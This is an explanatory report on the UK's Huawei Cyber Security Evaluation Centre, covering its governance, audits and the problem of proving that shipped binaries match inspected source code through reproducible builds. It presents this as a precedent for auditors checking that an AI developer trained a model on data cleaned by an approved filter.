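# The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre as a precedent for checking that an audited AI data filter was used in training

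## What was the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, and why did the UK set it up?

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) was a laboratory in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where engineers examined the software in Huawei's telecommunications equipment for the British government and the companies that run UK networks. Its history illustrates a problem any inspector can face, which is that the people relying on an approval may be using something other than what was inspected. The centre's engineers read Huawei's source code, the text that programmers write, but the networks ran machine code produced from source code. For years nobody could show that the two matched.

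The centre opened in November 2010, ten years before the UK government announced that Huawei would have to leave the country's 5G networks. Huawei, a Chinese company, owned and funded the centre, but the centre's staff held British security clearances. From 2014, a board with a government chairman judged their work. Auditors of artificial intelligence may soon have a similar need to know whether a developer trained a model on the data that an auditor approved.

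### How Huawei equipment came into UK networks

In 2003 BT, the former state telephone monopoly, invited bids to supply its 21st Century Network, which was meant to carry all of its traffic, including landline calls, over fibre-optic cable using the Internet Protocol. BT talked to more than 300 potential suppliers over two years and named eight preferred ones on 28 April 2005 (BT, 2005). Huawei and Fujitsu were to supply the access equipment, which links customers' lines to the network. Huawei and Ciena were to supply the optical electronics, which send signals down the cables between the larger nodes. BT planned 30,000 access nodes, according to *Fujitsu Shares Its 21CN Success* (2005) in the trade publication Light Reading. Marconi, a British manufacturer, competed but was not chosen. In a statement printed by RCR Wireless, its chief executive said that Marconi's products had done extremely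 well technically but that the company could not meet BT's "commercial requirements".

BT signed the contract with Huawei in December 2005, and its statement of 22 December appears in Light Reading's *BT Signs 21CN Deals* (2005). The often-quoted figure of £10 billion is BT's ceiling for the whole five-year programme, and the statement doesn't include a value for Huawei's share. Some official accounts put the deal earlier, including the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* (2015), which dates Huawei's successful bid to 2004, but BT's own announcements from the time are better evidence. Huawei's equipment went into the network from January 2007.

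In 2003 BT told government officials about Huawei's interest. Most of what is known about their response comes from *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), a report by the Intelligence and Security Committee, the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence agencies. Officials set up a working group under the director of CESG, the information-security arm of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. In 2004 the government's Intelligence and Security Co-ordinator offered BT technical help but wrote that the company would "have to take its own commercial decision". In March 2005 a government advisory body recommended that operators (the companies that run networks) not use "an untrusted supplier's equipment". A month later BT put Huawei on its list.

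No minister heard of the security concerns until January 2006, when the Co-ordinator asked the Home Secretary to let officials help BT monitor Huawei's work. The Trade Secretary had discussed the contract with BT in 2005, but only as a matter of competition, and her officials did not raise security then. The UK Government conceded in its *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee's Report of Session 2013-14* (2013) that ministers should have known.

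Official documents nevertheless treat these years as a period of control. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) calls 2018 the fifteenth year of the government's "active management" of Huawei's presence, which makes 2004 the first. That fits GCHQ's evidence to the committee that BT had protective measures in place from 2004. So for about the first two years of this active management, no minister knew about the security question.

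### Why the government chose inspection over exclusion

The concern began with Huawei's possible ties to the Chinese state. Ren Zhengfei, a former officer of the People's Liberation Army, founded the company in 1987, and the British authorities regarded China as one of the main sources of state-sponsored cyber attacks. Huawei denied direct links with the Chinese government or military and said it was 98.6% employee-owned, but the committee found its finances unclear. In early 2008 the Security Service (MI5) told the committee that the Chinese state might, in theory, exploit weaknesses in Huawei's equipment to get into BT's network. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepares intelligence assessments for ministers, warned that such an attack "would be very difficult to detect or prevent" and could let China secretly intercept traffic or disrupt it. Accidental programming mistakes were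 also a danger, because a third party could find and exploit them.

The government could have blocked the contract by issuing a direction to BT under section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984. Officials at first told the committee that they had had no means of blocking it, but the Cabinet Office later acknowledged this power. The Act's powers also extended to requiring access to source code. Officials decided against a direction because BT could have claimed compensation, which the government estimated at hundreds of millions of pounds, and because they feared the effect on trade and diplomacy with China.

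By 2013, Australia had kept Huawei out of its national broadband network, and a committee of the US House of Representatives had called Huawei equipment a risk to core national-security interests. The UK's Intelligence and Security Committee strongly criticised the handling of the BT contract but did not ask for a ban. It thought a rule against Chinese companies would be impractical and protect little, because most manufacturers, wherever they were based, made or bought parts in China, and probably only Huawei and Ericsson could supply a complete 4G system from their own equipment. The UK Government agreed that it could not sensibly confine operators to British suppliers.

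The supply-chain argument is weaker than it looks, because a company that buys components in China still writes its own software and sends out its own updates. GCHQ thought updates were the most likely place to hide malicious code, so the supplier's control over the software was a separate risk, wherever the parts came from. That risk is a reason to inspect the software if the supplier is let in, and perhaps a reason to keep the supplier out.

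GCHQ told the committee in 2008 that the software in such equipment ran to "over a million lines of code" and that no one could read that much and be sure of catching every flaw. Nobody in government claimed that inspection would do so. The Cabinet Office wanted the centre to reduce the risk of using Huawei equipment to roughly that of using equipment from established manufacturers, including large American ones.

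### From BT's own checks to the Oversight Board

At first, BT did the checking itself. It set up security teams that worked with GCHQ and wrote security terms into its contract with Huawei. This arrangement suited a single customer, but Huawei then won business from other operators, including Vodafone, O2 and TalkTalk. In February 2010, the government raised its concerns with Huawei's British subsidiary and proposed an evaluation centre. Huawei had a commercial reason to accept because it wanted to show other governments that it had nothing to hide.

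About 30 industry representatives attended the centre's opening ceremony on 24 November 2010, according to Huawei's announcement, which Electronic Specifier published as *Huawei Opens Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in the UK*. The centre's managing director compared it to a glasshouse. John Suffolk, then the UK government's chief information officer, opened the centre with a senior Huawei executive. By 2012, Suffolk was Huawei's global cyber security officer.

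The centre was originally meant to assess hardware and software upgrades before operators installed them and to take only random samples of new equipment, a narrower brief than the later debate suggests. Operators could choose whether to use the centre, and in early 2013 three of the five that bought from Huawei did. The centre was one of several protections. Network designs limited where Huawei equipment could be placed and made it easier to monitor, operators put security requirements in their contracts, and GCHQ did its own technical work to check and extend the centre's findings.

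The centre started slowly. To judge a product, its engineers needed both the product's own code and the platform code, which is software shared by several products. Huawei's headquarters had never let both out of China and hesitated to do so. The centre proposed a solution, which Huawei accepted, and downloaded the first platform code in March 2012, sixteen months after opening. It had 18 staff that spring and 22 by January 2013.

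In a June 2013 report, the Intelligence and Security Committee questioned why the centre was only then nearing full operation, more than seven years after BT awarded the contract. It objected more strongly to Huawei's ownership of the centre. Its members had assumed that Huawei paid for the centre and GCHQ ran it. When they learned otherwise, they called the arrangement self-policing and recommended that GCHQ employ the staff. The government asked its National Security Adviser, Kim Darroch, to review the arrangement. His *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (December 2013) recommended keeping the staff on Huawei's payroll, mainly because employees had access to code, equipment and design teams that outsiders might not. It also recommended a board to assess the centre's performance and check its independence. The Oversight Board began work in early 2014 under Ciaran Martin, then GCHQ's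 director general for cyber security and later head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that took over this work.

The published debate in 2013 was mainly about who employed the people reading the code. There was far less discussion of whether the code they read was the code running on Huawei's equipment. To see why that matters, readers need to know how a program gets from the programmer to the machine.

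### Source code and the software that runs

A program starts as source code, which is text. Take a router, a device that passes traffic between networks, and suppose that it should lock an account after too many wrong passwords. Its source code might contain this line:

`if (failed_logins > 5) lock_account();`

A person who has never programmed can more or less follow it: the sixth wrong password locks the account. The router's processor cannot use it in that form. A translating program, the compiler, has to turn it into a binary, a file of numbers that the processor carries out as instructions. On one common family of processors the test in that line could become five bytes, here in the notation that programmers use for them:

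`83 F8 05 7F 0A`

These instructions tell the processor to compare a stored number with 5 and to jump to another place in the program if it is larger. The binary keeps the 5 but not the names, so nothing indicates that the number counts wrong passwords or that the jump leads to a locked account. An expert can work backwards from a binary to a fair idea of its purpose, but this is slow even for a few hundred instructions, and telecommunications equipment contains millions. Source code keeps the names, as well as the programmers' comments and the division of the program into named parts. This is why access to it was so useful to the centre. The Intelligence and Security Committee described source code as "almost English" and noted that improper coding is relatively easy to spot at that stage.

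Compiling is one step in a longer process called the build. A build collects the right source files, adds ready-made code from other suppliers, compiles everything with particular tools and settings, and packages the result so that an operator can install it. Programmers also call the result a build. If the manufacturer later decides that five wrong passwords are too many, a programmer changes the 5 to a 3 and runs the build again, and the company releases a new version, say 1.1. It may send customers the whole program or only a patch, which is a small update to the software they already have. Either way, the router now runs a binary that did not exist when the inspector read version 1.0.

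Suppose the inspector has approved the line with the 5 in it, and somebody then changes one byte of the finished binary from `05` to `7F`, which stands for 127. The router will now allow 127 wrong passwords and lock the account on the next one. The source code has not changed, so rereading it would not reveal the difference. The binary can also differ from the inspected source without any ill will. A manufacturer may build from last month's files by mistake, leave test code in the package, or send out a patch after the inspection. An inspector who reads the source can learn what a binary built faithfully from it would do, but not whether the finished binary was built that way.

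According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's 2019 report, it had "always been part of the mitigation strategy" to make sure that the code the centre examined was exactly the code that was compiled into the binaries in UK equipment. Without a way to show this, the report says, nobody could vouch for the products in use from end to end. The report also cautions that a proven link between source and binary is not evidence of good engineering or security.

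### The same question about a trained model

An AI language model also reaches its users in a form that people cannot easily read. Its developer gathers a vast collection of text, the training data, and runs it through a data filter made up of rules and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories). The filter removes material that the developer does not want the model to learn from, such as instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. The developer then trains the model on the remaining text, in a long computation that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The developer puts these weights to use, much as an operator installs the binary, and they contain no list of the documents that shaped them. An outside auditor can read the filter, test it on samples and approve it. But the developer may still, by accident or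 on purpose, train on data that an older filter produced or add unfiltered data halfway through training. The auditor therefore needs a way to find out whether the model that people are using was trained on data cleaned by the approved filter.

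## How could a centre owned by Huawei inspect Huawei's code for the government?

Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and employed everyone who worked there. The British government vetted those employees, led the choice of their director and approved the list of products they examined. Most of the rules governing the centre were meant to keep Huawei's money from influencing its findings, and the yearly audits suggest that they largely worked, but the rules did little to ensure that the centre was reading the right code.

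### The charge of self-policing

In July 2013 the UK Government printed the Intelligence and Security Committee's recommendations alongside its replies. The committee had written that a self-policing arrangement was "highly unlikely either to provide, or to be seen to be providing" enough assurance. Its objection was partly about appearances, so even an honest centre staffed by Huawei employees would not have fully resolved it. GCHQ had argued that having Huawei employ the staff had advantages, but the committee did not find this compelling on the evidence it had seen.

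If the government found that GCHQ could not employ the staff, the committee wanted, at a minimum, for GCHQ to have greater oversight of the centre and a formal duty to validate and audit its work, and for the government to help select the staff.

The government answered this part of the criticism in one sentence, noting the concerns and promising to consider them in the National Security Adviser's review.

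The arrangement that followed the review nearly met the committee's minimum. GCHQ chaired the Oversight Board, led senior appointments and reviewed the centre's technical competence every year, and an outside firm audited the centre's independence from Huawei. The government did less on staff selection than the committee had asked. It helped choose three senior managers, but could block other staff only by refusing them security clearance.

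### Money and the director's authority

The centre's managers drew up a budget each year and Huawei's headquarters approved it, so Huawei could limit the amount of inspection without interfering in any particular finding. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2016*, the centre had 30 staff and Huawei had provided money for 37. But UK networks were growing more complex, and the Board hoped Huawei would take this into account when it revisited the budget later that year. Board members could raise a dispute about resources with the whole Board, but Huawei still had to provide the money.

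Once Huawei had approved the budget, the director needed to be free to spend it. Huawei's headquarters gave the director authority over the centre's finances, staffing and purchasing in a document called the Letter of Authority (or Letter of Authorisation). The Board left the letter out of its published reports because it was commercially sensitive, so outsiders cannot judge how much authority it delegated. GCHQ kept a copy, and the Board called the terms appropriate. The Board also withheld a service-level agreement that set out how quickly headquarters had to supply code and equipment.

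However, the letter had two known weaknesses. The accountancy firm Ernst & Young, which audited the centre's independence, found in its first audit that the letter did not explicitly allow the director to refuse work for Huawei's customers outside the UK. CESG, at GCHQ, knew that the centre had already evaluated some products for such customers. This work had not disrupted the UK programme, but nothing guaranteed that it never would, and the issue was still unresolved a year later. The second weakness was that the letter had to be renewed. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), the letter then in force expired on 20 December 2020, and Huawei was late in issuing the next one. The centre kept working, but for a time its director had no current document showing that he could run it independently.

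GCHQ and Huawei chose that director jointly. Andrew Hopkins, a former senior manager at GCHQ, was retiring, so Huawei drafted a job specification for his successor and GCHQ agreed it. A recruitment firm found candidates, and the two sides together picked three to interview. Ciaran Martin of GCHQ, the Board's chairman, led the interview panel, which also included GCHQ's technical director, Ian Levy, and Huawei's global cyber security officer, John Suffolk. Hopkins attended as an adviser. Under a memorandum between GCHQ and Huawei, the decision had to be unanimous, so either side could veto a candidate.

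They chose David Pollington, who had spent twelve years at Microsoft and already held the necessary clearance. He travelled to Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen in January 2015, where the company ratified his appointment, and he started work on 2 March. Huawei normally put new employees on probation, which could have delayed his financial authority, so GCHQ negotiated an exception. The handover was complete by June. The memorandum also covered the centre's technical director and the director who managed its evaluation programme.

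Huawei kept one source of influence over the centre's director. The chief executive of Huawei's British subsidiary had discretion over the director's bonus, which was a significant part of the director's pay. Ernst & Young warned that a chief executive could use the bonus to encourage certain behaviour, whatever the centre's performance. The Board and CESG considered the risk and accepted it. They had been stricter about other staff's pay. In its first audit, Ernst & Young had found that Huawei could set staff bonuses without the approval of the centre's managers. By the following year, the managers were awarding the bonuses and headquarters was confirming them unchanged.

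### Vetting, recruitment and premises

Everyone at the centre had to obtain Developed Vetting, the security clearance required for members of the intelligence services, which allows frequent, uncontrolled access to classified information. GCHQ, and later the NCSC, sponsored the applications. Vetting could begin only after a recruit had started the job, so new employees worked under escort during a probation period that typically lasted six months.

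This requirement made recruitment slow. Between April and December 2015, the centre received 359 applications, held 115 telephone interviews and 29 interviews in person, and made 12 offers. Nine people accepted, but one of them withdrew before starting. Recruitment agencies put forward 67 candidates who did not meet the basic requirements for Developed Vetting. The Board thought these candidates would almost certainly have failed a lower level of clearance too. It did not think such losses unusual for advanced security work, but it acknowledged that the vetting rule shrank an already small pool of talent. The centre's research depended on what the Board called "a few very talented people".

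The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* records that three people passed the initial checks and started work, but then failed their vetting, and the centre removed them. The Board considered the risk small because colleagues had supervised all three. Vetting slowed further during the pandemic, and one employee still lacked clearance after 12 months. The Board said that nobody awaiting clearance had access to sensitive data.

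Six resignations at one point reduced the centre's workforce to 34, but it had grown to 39 by the end of 2019, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020). A year later it again had 39 employees. This was a small staff for a centre that was trying to examine every relevant Huawei product in the UK at least once every two years.

By 2016 the centre was also running out of room. Huawei paid for a larger building in the Banbury area, but GCHQ, the centre and Huawei's headquarters had to agree its design and security, and the Oversight Board had to approve them. The Board expected the move to finish in the last quarter of 2018. In the new building, the engineers could set up copies of several operators' networks at once and test the equipment as those operators used it. In 2020 the pandemic limited how many people could work in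 the building, so the engineers had less time for the most sensitive tasks, which could be done only there.

### Who chose the products and who received the findings

The centre could not examine everything at once, so whoever chose the products had considerable influence over what it might find. The operators, the NCSC and the centre set priorities together each year. From 2015 they ranked types of equipment by how much damage a flaw could cause and how likely an attacker was to be able to reach and exploit it. The calculation included the manufacturer's market share but nothing specific to Huawei, so it could have been used for any supplier. They rated radio equipment for mobile networks as a particularly significant risk. The group also had to stop any one operator from filling the programme with its own commercial priorities.

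GCHQ, and later one of the NCSC's technical directors, approved the programme on behalf of the Oversight Board. The Board did not normally see the details, because an operator's request for an evaluation revealed what it planned to install and when, and BT, Vodafone and Huawei all had representatives on the Board. Keeping the operators' plans confidential therefore weakened the Board's oversight of Huawei. In its second audit, Ernst & Young warned that the Board might not be able to tell if Huawei pressured the centre to change the programme, and recommended that the Board formally approve the plan. GCHQ's approval was some protection, but in the fourth audit, for the second year running, Ernst & Young could find no record that the NCSC had approved the programme.

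From 2012 the centre reported each flaw it found to three recipients at the same time: the government's experts at GCHQ (later the NCSC), the affected operators, and Huawei's headquarters. The experts needed the report to judge the national risk, the operators to protect their networks, and Huawei to repair the product. Reporting to all three at once also kept Huawei from softening a report or preparing a defence before its customers saw the evidence.

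As an exception to the rule, the centre could withhold the full details of a nationally significant flaw from Huawei while the government and the operators assessed the danger and took precautions. The Board described such cases as rare and confirmed that one had occurred in 2019, but did not identify the flaw.

The centre's reports did not always reach the government when they should have. From 1 July to 20 November 2015, the centre could not send its encrypted reports to CESG because CESG had let its encryption key expire. The operators still received them, and the centre raised the most serious problems with CESG directly, but CESG could not use the reports during that time to look for signs of interference by Huawei. In 2019, three reports reached Huawei before the centre had formally given them to the NCSC or the operators. All three concerned flaws that the centre rated as low in impact.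 The centre then changed its software so that nobody could generate a report for Huawei until one existed for the British recipients.

The public learned about the centre mainly through the Board's yearly report to the National Security Adviser. Board members could not disclose confidential information without its owner's written consent. The Board nevertheless decided in its reports for 2016, 2018, 2020 and 2021 that it did not need a confidential annex, and said that the published text was its full analysis. That claim covers only the Board's reasoning, because the underlying audit reports and the centre's individual findings stayed confidential.

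All of the Board's members approved these reports, including the senior Huawei executive who served as deputy chair. GCHQ had the right to settle any disagreement, but the Board worked by consensus. The need for Huawei's consent may have softened some passages, though this can't be checked from the published record. The reports still contained severe criticism, and Huawei could hardly dismiss conclusions that its own representatives had accepted.

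### What Ernst & Young tested

In 2014 GCHQ invited three audit firms to consider the job and recommend a suitable standard. It appointed Ernst & Young, which was still doing the audits seven years later. The government paid for the audits, but Huawei had a say in the choice of auditor because both the chair and the deputy chair had to agree to it. The auditors held Developed Vetting clearance.

Ernst & Young followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work on subjects other than past financial accounts. This kind of audit examines controls, the rules and procedures an organisation uses to prevent a particular problem. The auditors agreed the scope and reviewed the controls on paper, rehearsed their tests, and then carried out the full audit around the end of the year. For example, if a control required Huawei to deliver software within 15 working days of a request, they took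 a sample of requests and compared the request and delivery dates.

The tests covered finance and budgeting, personnel, purchasing, the planning of evaluations, cooperation from the rest of Huawei, and the reporting of results. In each area, Ernst & Young looked for ways Huawei might exert undue influence. The Oversight Board agreed that the firm would not assess the centre's technical ability, the competence of its staff or the quality of its testing. The audit also excluded physical security, access to the centre's computer systems and emergency plans. Because it excluded the governance model too, Ernst & Young could report on how well the rules worked but not on whether a centre owned by Huawei was a sensible way to inspect Huawei.

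GCHQ reviewed the centre's technical work each year and consistently found the centre competent. GCHQ was well qualified to judge this, but it also chaired the Board, approved the evaluation programme and directed the centre's basic research. The arrangement therefore had an outside check on Huawei's influence but no comparable check on GCHQ's technical judgement.

The auditors looked closely at what they were asked to examine. In their second audit, for example, they noticed that the centre's cleaners came from a firm on Huawei's list of preferred suppliers rather than the centre's own list. The cleaners entered secure areas under escort, and neither GCHQ nor the centre was worried about them.

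Late deliveries from Huawei were a more persistent problem. In the audit for 2015, Huawei had missed the deadline for one of four software requests and one of 21 hardware requests. It attributed these delays to a technical limit in its transfer system and a delay at customs, and the Board accepted that the company was not to blame. For 2019, Huawei was late on three of 27 software requests and five of 30 hardware requests, and one of the late software deliveries held up a review. For 2020, it was late on six of nine hardware requests. The numbers are small, and the Board was satisfied in 2021 that the delays had not affected the centre's work, but it still listed the problem as unresolved six years after the first of these cases. A deadline does little to guarantee cooperation if the supplier can keep missing it without consequence.

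### Clean audits and falling assurance

For the first three years, the audits and the HCSEC Oversight Board's overall verdict were both favourable. In its *HCSEC Report* for 2014–15, the Board said it drew "considerable confidence" from Ernst & Young's opinion that the centre's controls supported its independence. The Board concluded that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that the risks from Huawei's equipment were sufficiently mitigated. It reached the same conclusion in 2016 and in its 2017 report to the National Security Adviser.

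In 2018 the HCSEC Oversight Board's judgements of the centre's independence and of the security risks diverged. Ernst & Young again found no high- or medium-priority problems, only two minor weaknesses, both involving missing records, and the Board declared that the centre's independence was "operating robustly and effectively". In the same report, however, the Board said it could now give only limited assurance about the risks to national security. In 2020 it still reported no major concerns about independence and kept its technical assurance at the reduced level.

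These results are consistent. In 2018 the HCSEC Oversight Board blamed Huawei's engineering, including the missing link between the source code the centre examined and the software the operators used. It said the centre's staff and their abilities were not at fault. An engineer could be free of Huawei's influence and still be unable to tell whether the code under review matched the software on the network's equipment. Ernst & Young's tests could not show this either. The firm could report that a software package had arrived 30 days after the centre asked for it, but the package's technical contents were outside its remit.

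During its first audit, Ernst & Young learned that CESG and the centre could decide to leave a whole class of information out of an evaluation, and that only one team in CESG would judge whether this mattered. It warned the Board that not knowing about such decisions could give it "a false level of comfort" about the results. CESG and the centre agreed to tell the Board about these limits. This was sensible, but it could help only with omissions they already knew about.

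### American sanctions and a contractual matter

Huawei's ownership eventually subjected the centre to US export restrictions, a problem unrelated to the honesty of its staff. In May 2019 the US government put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American goods and technology to the organisations named on it. It also listed Huawei's British subsidiary, which included the centre. The restrictions therefore applied to British engineers who had intelligence-grade clearance and were inspecting Huawei under a programme the British government had approved. In some cases they had trouble buying or importing tools and equipment for security tests.

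The centre kept to its evaluation schedule in 2019, but the Board said that it would need a more lasting solution. In 2020 the United States tightened the sanctions, and the centre's productivity fell. On 1 November 2020, with the NCSC's agreement, Huawei transferred the centre to Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, a new company that was not on the Entity List and existed only to hold the centre. The Board called this the only option that would keep the centre in operation. Huawei remained the ultimate owner, and the controls on independence and the yearly audit stayed the same.

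The sanctions also affected the centre in a way that the new company could not prevent. Huawei had begun to replace American components in its products with parts designed elsewhere. The centre began analysing these modified products in late 2019 and found that it would have to put more effort into examining hardware to reach the same level of confidence. The Board expected that the extra work might limit the number of products the centre could review and therefore the number operators could use. After a further change to the American rules in May 2020, the NCSC feared that it could no longer provide enough assurance for some products and advised operators to stop buying them.

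The other strain in 2020 concerned which products the centre analysed. The Board considered it vital that the NCSC alone decide this, free from legal or practical constraints. It reported that "a contractual matter" had limited this freedom in practice that year. The Board linked the matter to uncertainty about the Telecommunications (Security) Bill, then before Parliament, which would give the government new powers over suppliers such as Huawei. It did not identify the contract or say what the NCSC had been unable to choose.

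Ernst & Young did not include the matter among the four problems it reported for the same year, although one of the areas it tested was how evaluations were planned. A control could work as written while a contract elsewhere restricted the decision that the control was supposed to protect. The Board repeated its position three times in its 2021 report and said that Huawei "understands" it, which is weaker than saying that Huawei agreed. Huawei did confirm that the centre would continue on the existing model, but only for 2021.

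## How can an inspector show that a running program was built from the code that was read?

An inspector who has read a program's source code can repeat the manufacturer's build and compare the result with the binary the manufacturer released. If every bit matches, the reviewed source produces the released program. The inspector can then compare the released binary with the copy on the customer's equipment to show that the running program also matches that source.

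The check is simplest if the build gives the same result every time. Engineers call such a build repeatable or reproducible. In *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk to developers of the Debian operating system, Levsen (2026) defined it as a build that any party can repeat, with the same source code, environment and instructions, to get bit-by-bit identical copies. Many ordinary builds are not reproducible. Two builds of the same source, run an hour apart, can produce different files even if nobody has interfered, and the inspector has to tell these harmless differences from tampering.

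### The steps of the check

The inspector begins by collecting everything that went into the build. Telecommunications software includes packages from other suppliers, which rely on further packages, and the inspector needs the exact version of each. The inspector also needs the compiler, the other build tools, their settings and the scripts that run them, because changing a setting can alter the binary.

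*An Experience Report on Producing Verifiable Builds for Large-Scale Commercial Systems* (Shi, Wen and colleagues, 2021) describes how Huawei supplied this material to auditors. Four of the five authors worked for Huawei, so this is the company's account of its own method. Huawei provided a virtual machine image (a complete computer in software form, with its operating system and tools installed), all the source code it had, and a document that recorded the settings and explained the expected differences. Its engineers used a tool that recorded each build command, the files the command read and wrote, and a hash of each file. A hash is a short fingerprint, calculated from a file's contents, that changes if any part of the file changes.

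The inspector then runs the build in a clean environment that contains only the listed tools. It matters who prepares this environment. Huawei's auditors ran the build themselves, but in a machine image that Huawei had made. The inspector must also be able to trust the compiler, because a corrupted one could add the same hidden instructions to both the manufacturer's binary and the inspector's, and the two would still match.

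When the build finishes, the inspector compares the hashes of the new files with those of the released files. Where two hashes differ, the inspector finds the bytes that differ, usually with a comparison tool such as diffoscope. The inspector must also look for files that exist in only one of the two sets, since a release could contain an extra program that the rebuild did not produce. The inspector then has to find a cause for each difference and test it before accepting it.

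Finally, the inspector compares the build with the installed copy, because an operator may have installed a different version or applied a patch, or an intruder may have altered a file after delivery. Distribution can also interfere with the comparison. In October 2025, the Reproducible Builds project (2025) reported that Google's Play Store had broken reproducible builds for the messaging app Signal. The inspector also needs a trustworthy way to read the equipment, since malicious software on a router could report the expected hashes instead of the real ones.

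### Why two honest builds differ

Levsen's list of common causes names "timestamps" six times, then build paths, then "all the rest", which he warned might include backdoors. The table lists the main causes that Shi and colleagues encountered at Huawei, with the usual remedies.

| Cause | What changes in the binary | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | A tool writes the time of the build into a file | Give every tool the same fixed date |
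| File paths | The compiler records the folder that held the source code | Tell the compiler to omit the path or write a standard one |
| File order | The computer lists a folder's files in no fixed order, and the build processes them as listed | Make the list come back in the same order each time |
| Random numbers | A tool generates a new serial number or identifier | Start the random-number generator from a fixed value |
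| Compiler behaviour | The compiler gives temporary files random names and writes the names into the binary | Choose a compiler option that fixes the names |
| Unset variables | The program picks up whatever bytes happened to be in memory | Correct the source code |
| Digital signatures | The manufacturer's signature differs from one build to the next | Leave the difference, record its place and explain it |

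Some of these remedies require changes to the source code or the build scripts. Huawei's engineers preferred to leave both unchanged where they could and control what the build tools received from the computer. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a small build that writes the current date to a text file, compiles a program that displays its own compilation time, and packs both into an archive. The archive is also timestamped, so all three files change with every build. The engineers' tool intercepted each request for the time and always returned 08:30:18 on 11 July 2020, so the time no longer made the files differ.

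One such rule can handle thousands of timestamps but can also break a build. If a script names its temporary files by the time, a stopped clock gives them all the same name and they overwrite one another. The engineers therefore kept a list of commands that still received the real time. Auditors could edit the rules and see how the binaries changed. They would also have good reason to inspect the interception tool, because it came from the company under review and intervened in the build meant to check that company.

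Other differences come from security measures. A digital signature shows customers that a file came from the manufacturer, and an inspector without the manufacturer's secret key cannot make the same signature. Operating systems also place programs at random memory addresses to make attacks harder, and Huawei's engineers found that one such address affected a value in Berkeley DB, a database package. Shi and colleagues advise explaining these differences and leaving the security measures in place.

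### An example with 1,000 files

Suppose an inspector rebuilds the software for a router and gets 1,000 files, the same number as in the release. The hashes of 960 files match. Thirty of the other 40 seem to differ because they contain the build date, and eight because they contain a folder name. The inspector sets the date and folder name to the manufacturer's values and builds again, and those 38 files now match. The last two still differ for unknown reasons.

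If the compiler is sound, the inspector may conclude that 998 of the released files correspond to the reviewed source, but the match is unproven for the release as a whole. Calling the product 99.8% verified would be misleading, because one of the two remaining files might check passwords, and a hidden change there could give an intruder control of the whole router. The inspector also has no evidence of tampering, since the manufacturer may have built those two files from a later version of the source.

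The work has still narrowed the search from 1,000 files to two. The inspector can ask the manufacturer for the missing explanation or, if it gives none, work backwards from the machine code of those two files, which would have been hopeless for all 1,000.

The explanation must also cover every byte that differs. In the earlier router example, somebody raised the limit on wrong passwords by changing a single byte. If the same file contained the build date, a hurried inspector could attribute the whole difference to the date and miss the other change. Rebuilding with the manufacturer's date would leave only the password-limit byte different. A successful rebuild is therefore better evidence than a plausible explanation.

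### Identical and equivalent binaries

Two binaries are identical if every bit is the same. Binary equivalence is a weaker standard that allows differences as long as somebody has explained them all. Shi and colleagues call a build "reproducible" if it meets the first standard and "verifiable" if it meets the second. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) cites research on "accountable builds", which similarly separates differences that an engineer can explain from those that nobody can.

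Anyone can check in seconds whether two builds are identical by comparing their hashes. If they differ, an expert has to judge whether they are equivalent, and experts can disagree about whether an explanation of the differences is good enough. Under Huawei's rule, an explanation counted only if an independent auditor could produce the differing file and agreed with the technical reason. That agreement may hold for only one release, because the differences can move or change in the next build and somebody then has to analyse them again. For a commercial product with signed files, though, equivalence may be the best available result.

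### How far large projects have got

In *Reproducible Builds*, Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021) presented repeatable builds as a defence against supply-chain attacks, in which somebody corrupts software between the author and the user. They drew on the experience of Debian, whose source code is public but whose users mostly install ready-made binaries. They also found a close connection between repeatable builds and quality control. Levsen's later account supports this. Contributors had fixed 4,347 bugs related to reproducibility by May 2026, and their constant rebuilding also exposed many programs that no longer built.

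Two Debian tests produce different figures. One is a stress test, which looks for anything that could make a build vary. In the Reproducible Builds project's June 2026 results for Debian's next version on amd64, a common processor type, 36,485 packages (95.4%) built reproducibly, 1,256 (3.3%) built but not reproducibly, and most of the rest did not build.

The other test starts from the packages that Debian distributes and repeats each build with the tools recorded at the time. According to Levsen, in May 2026 it matched 97.2% of packages for the same version and processor, with failures in 512 source packages. Results for other processors went as low as 91.1%. Release manager Paul Gevers argued in a message to Debian developers, *Re: bits from the release team* (2026), that this test, which some people call the easy one, answers the question that matters to users: whether anyone can reproduce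 the binaries they use. An inspector of telecommunications equipment also needs to know whether the binaries it runs can be reproduced.

Levsen's figures for trixie, the version before that one, were lower, at 95.6% for the main collection and 82.7% for its security updates. Only 15 source packages accounted for the failures among the updates, so that percentage could change quickly. The low rate for updates is still a weakness, given GCHQ's concern about malicious updates. Users can also run a program that counts the unmatched packages on their own computers, which in Levsen's example found 60 out of 2,268. The program relies on rebuilds of the packages as Debian distributes them, so finding a file altered after installation takes a separate check.

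Debian took more than a decade to require that packages build reproducibly. From 2017 its policy said that they should. In May, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that they must, and Debian's release software began to block new packages that fail the reproducibility test and existing ones that stop passing it. Packages that already failed could stay for the time being, and developers could ask for exceptions. Levsen called full reproducibility "a political decision and nothing technical". Given the 4,347 bug fixes, that slightly understates the technical work, but it is fair about the last few per cent.

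Huawei's results are harder to judge from outside. Shi and colleagues tested three large systems used in wireless networks, each with millions of lines of code and the largest with more than 72,000 files. They report in their summary that the share of verified files rose from less than 50% to 100%, but only one of the three systems started below half. In that system, 9 of 28 files matched at first on one platform and none of 37 on another. The other two systems started at 83% and 88%. After the engineers applied their method, all but seven files across the three systems matched, and they explained the seven mismatches.

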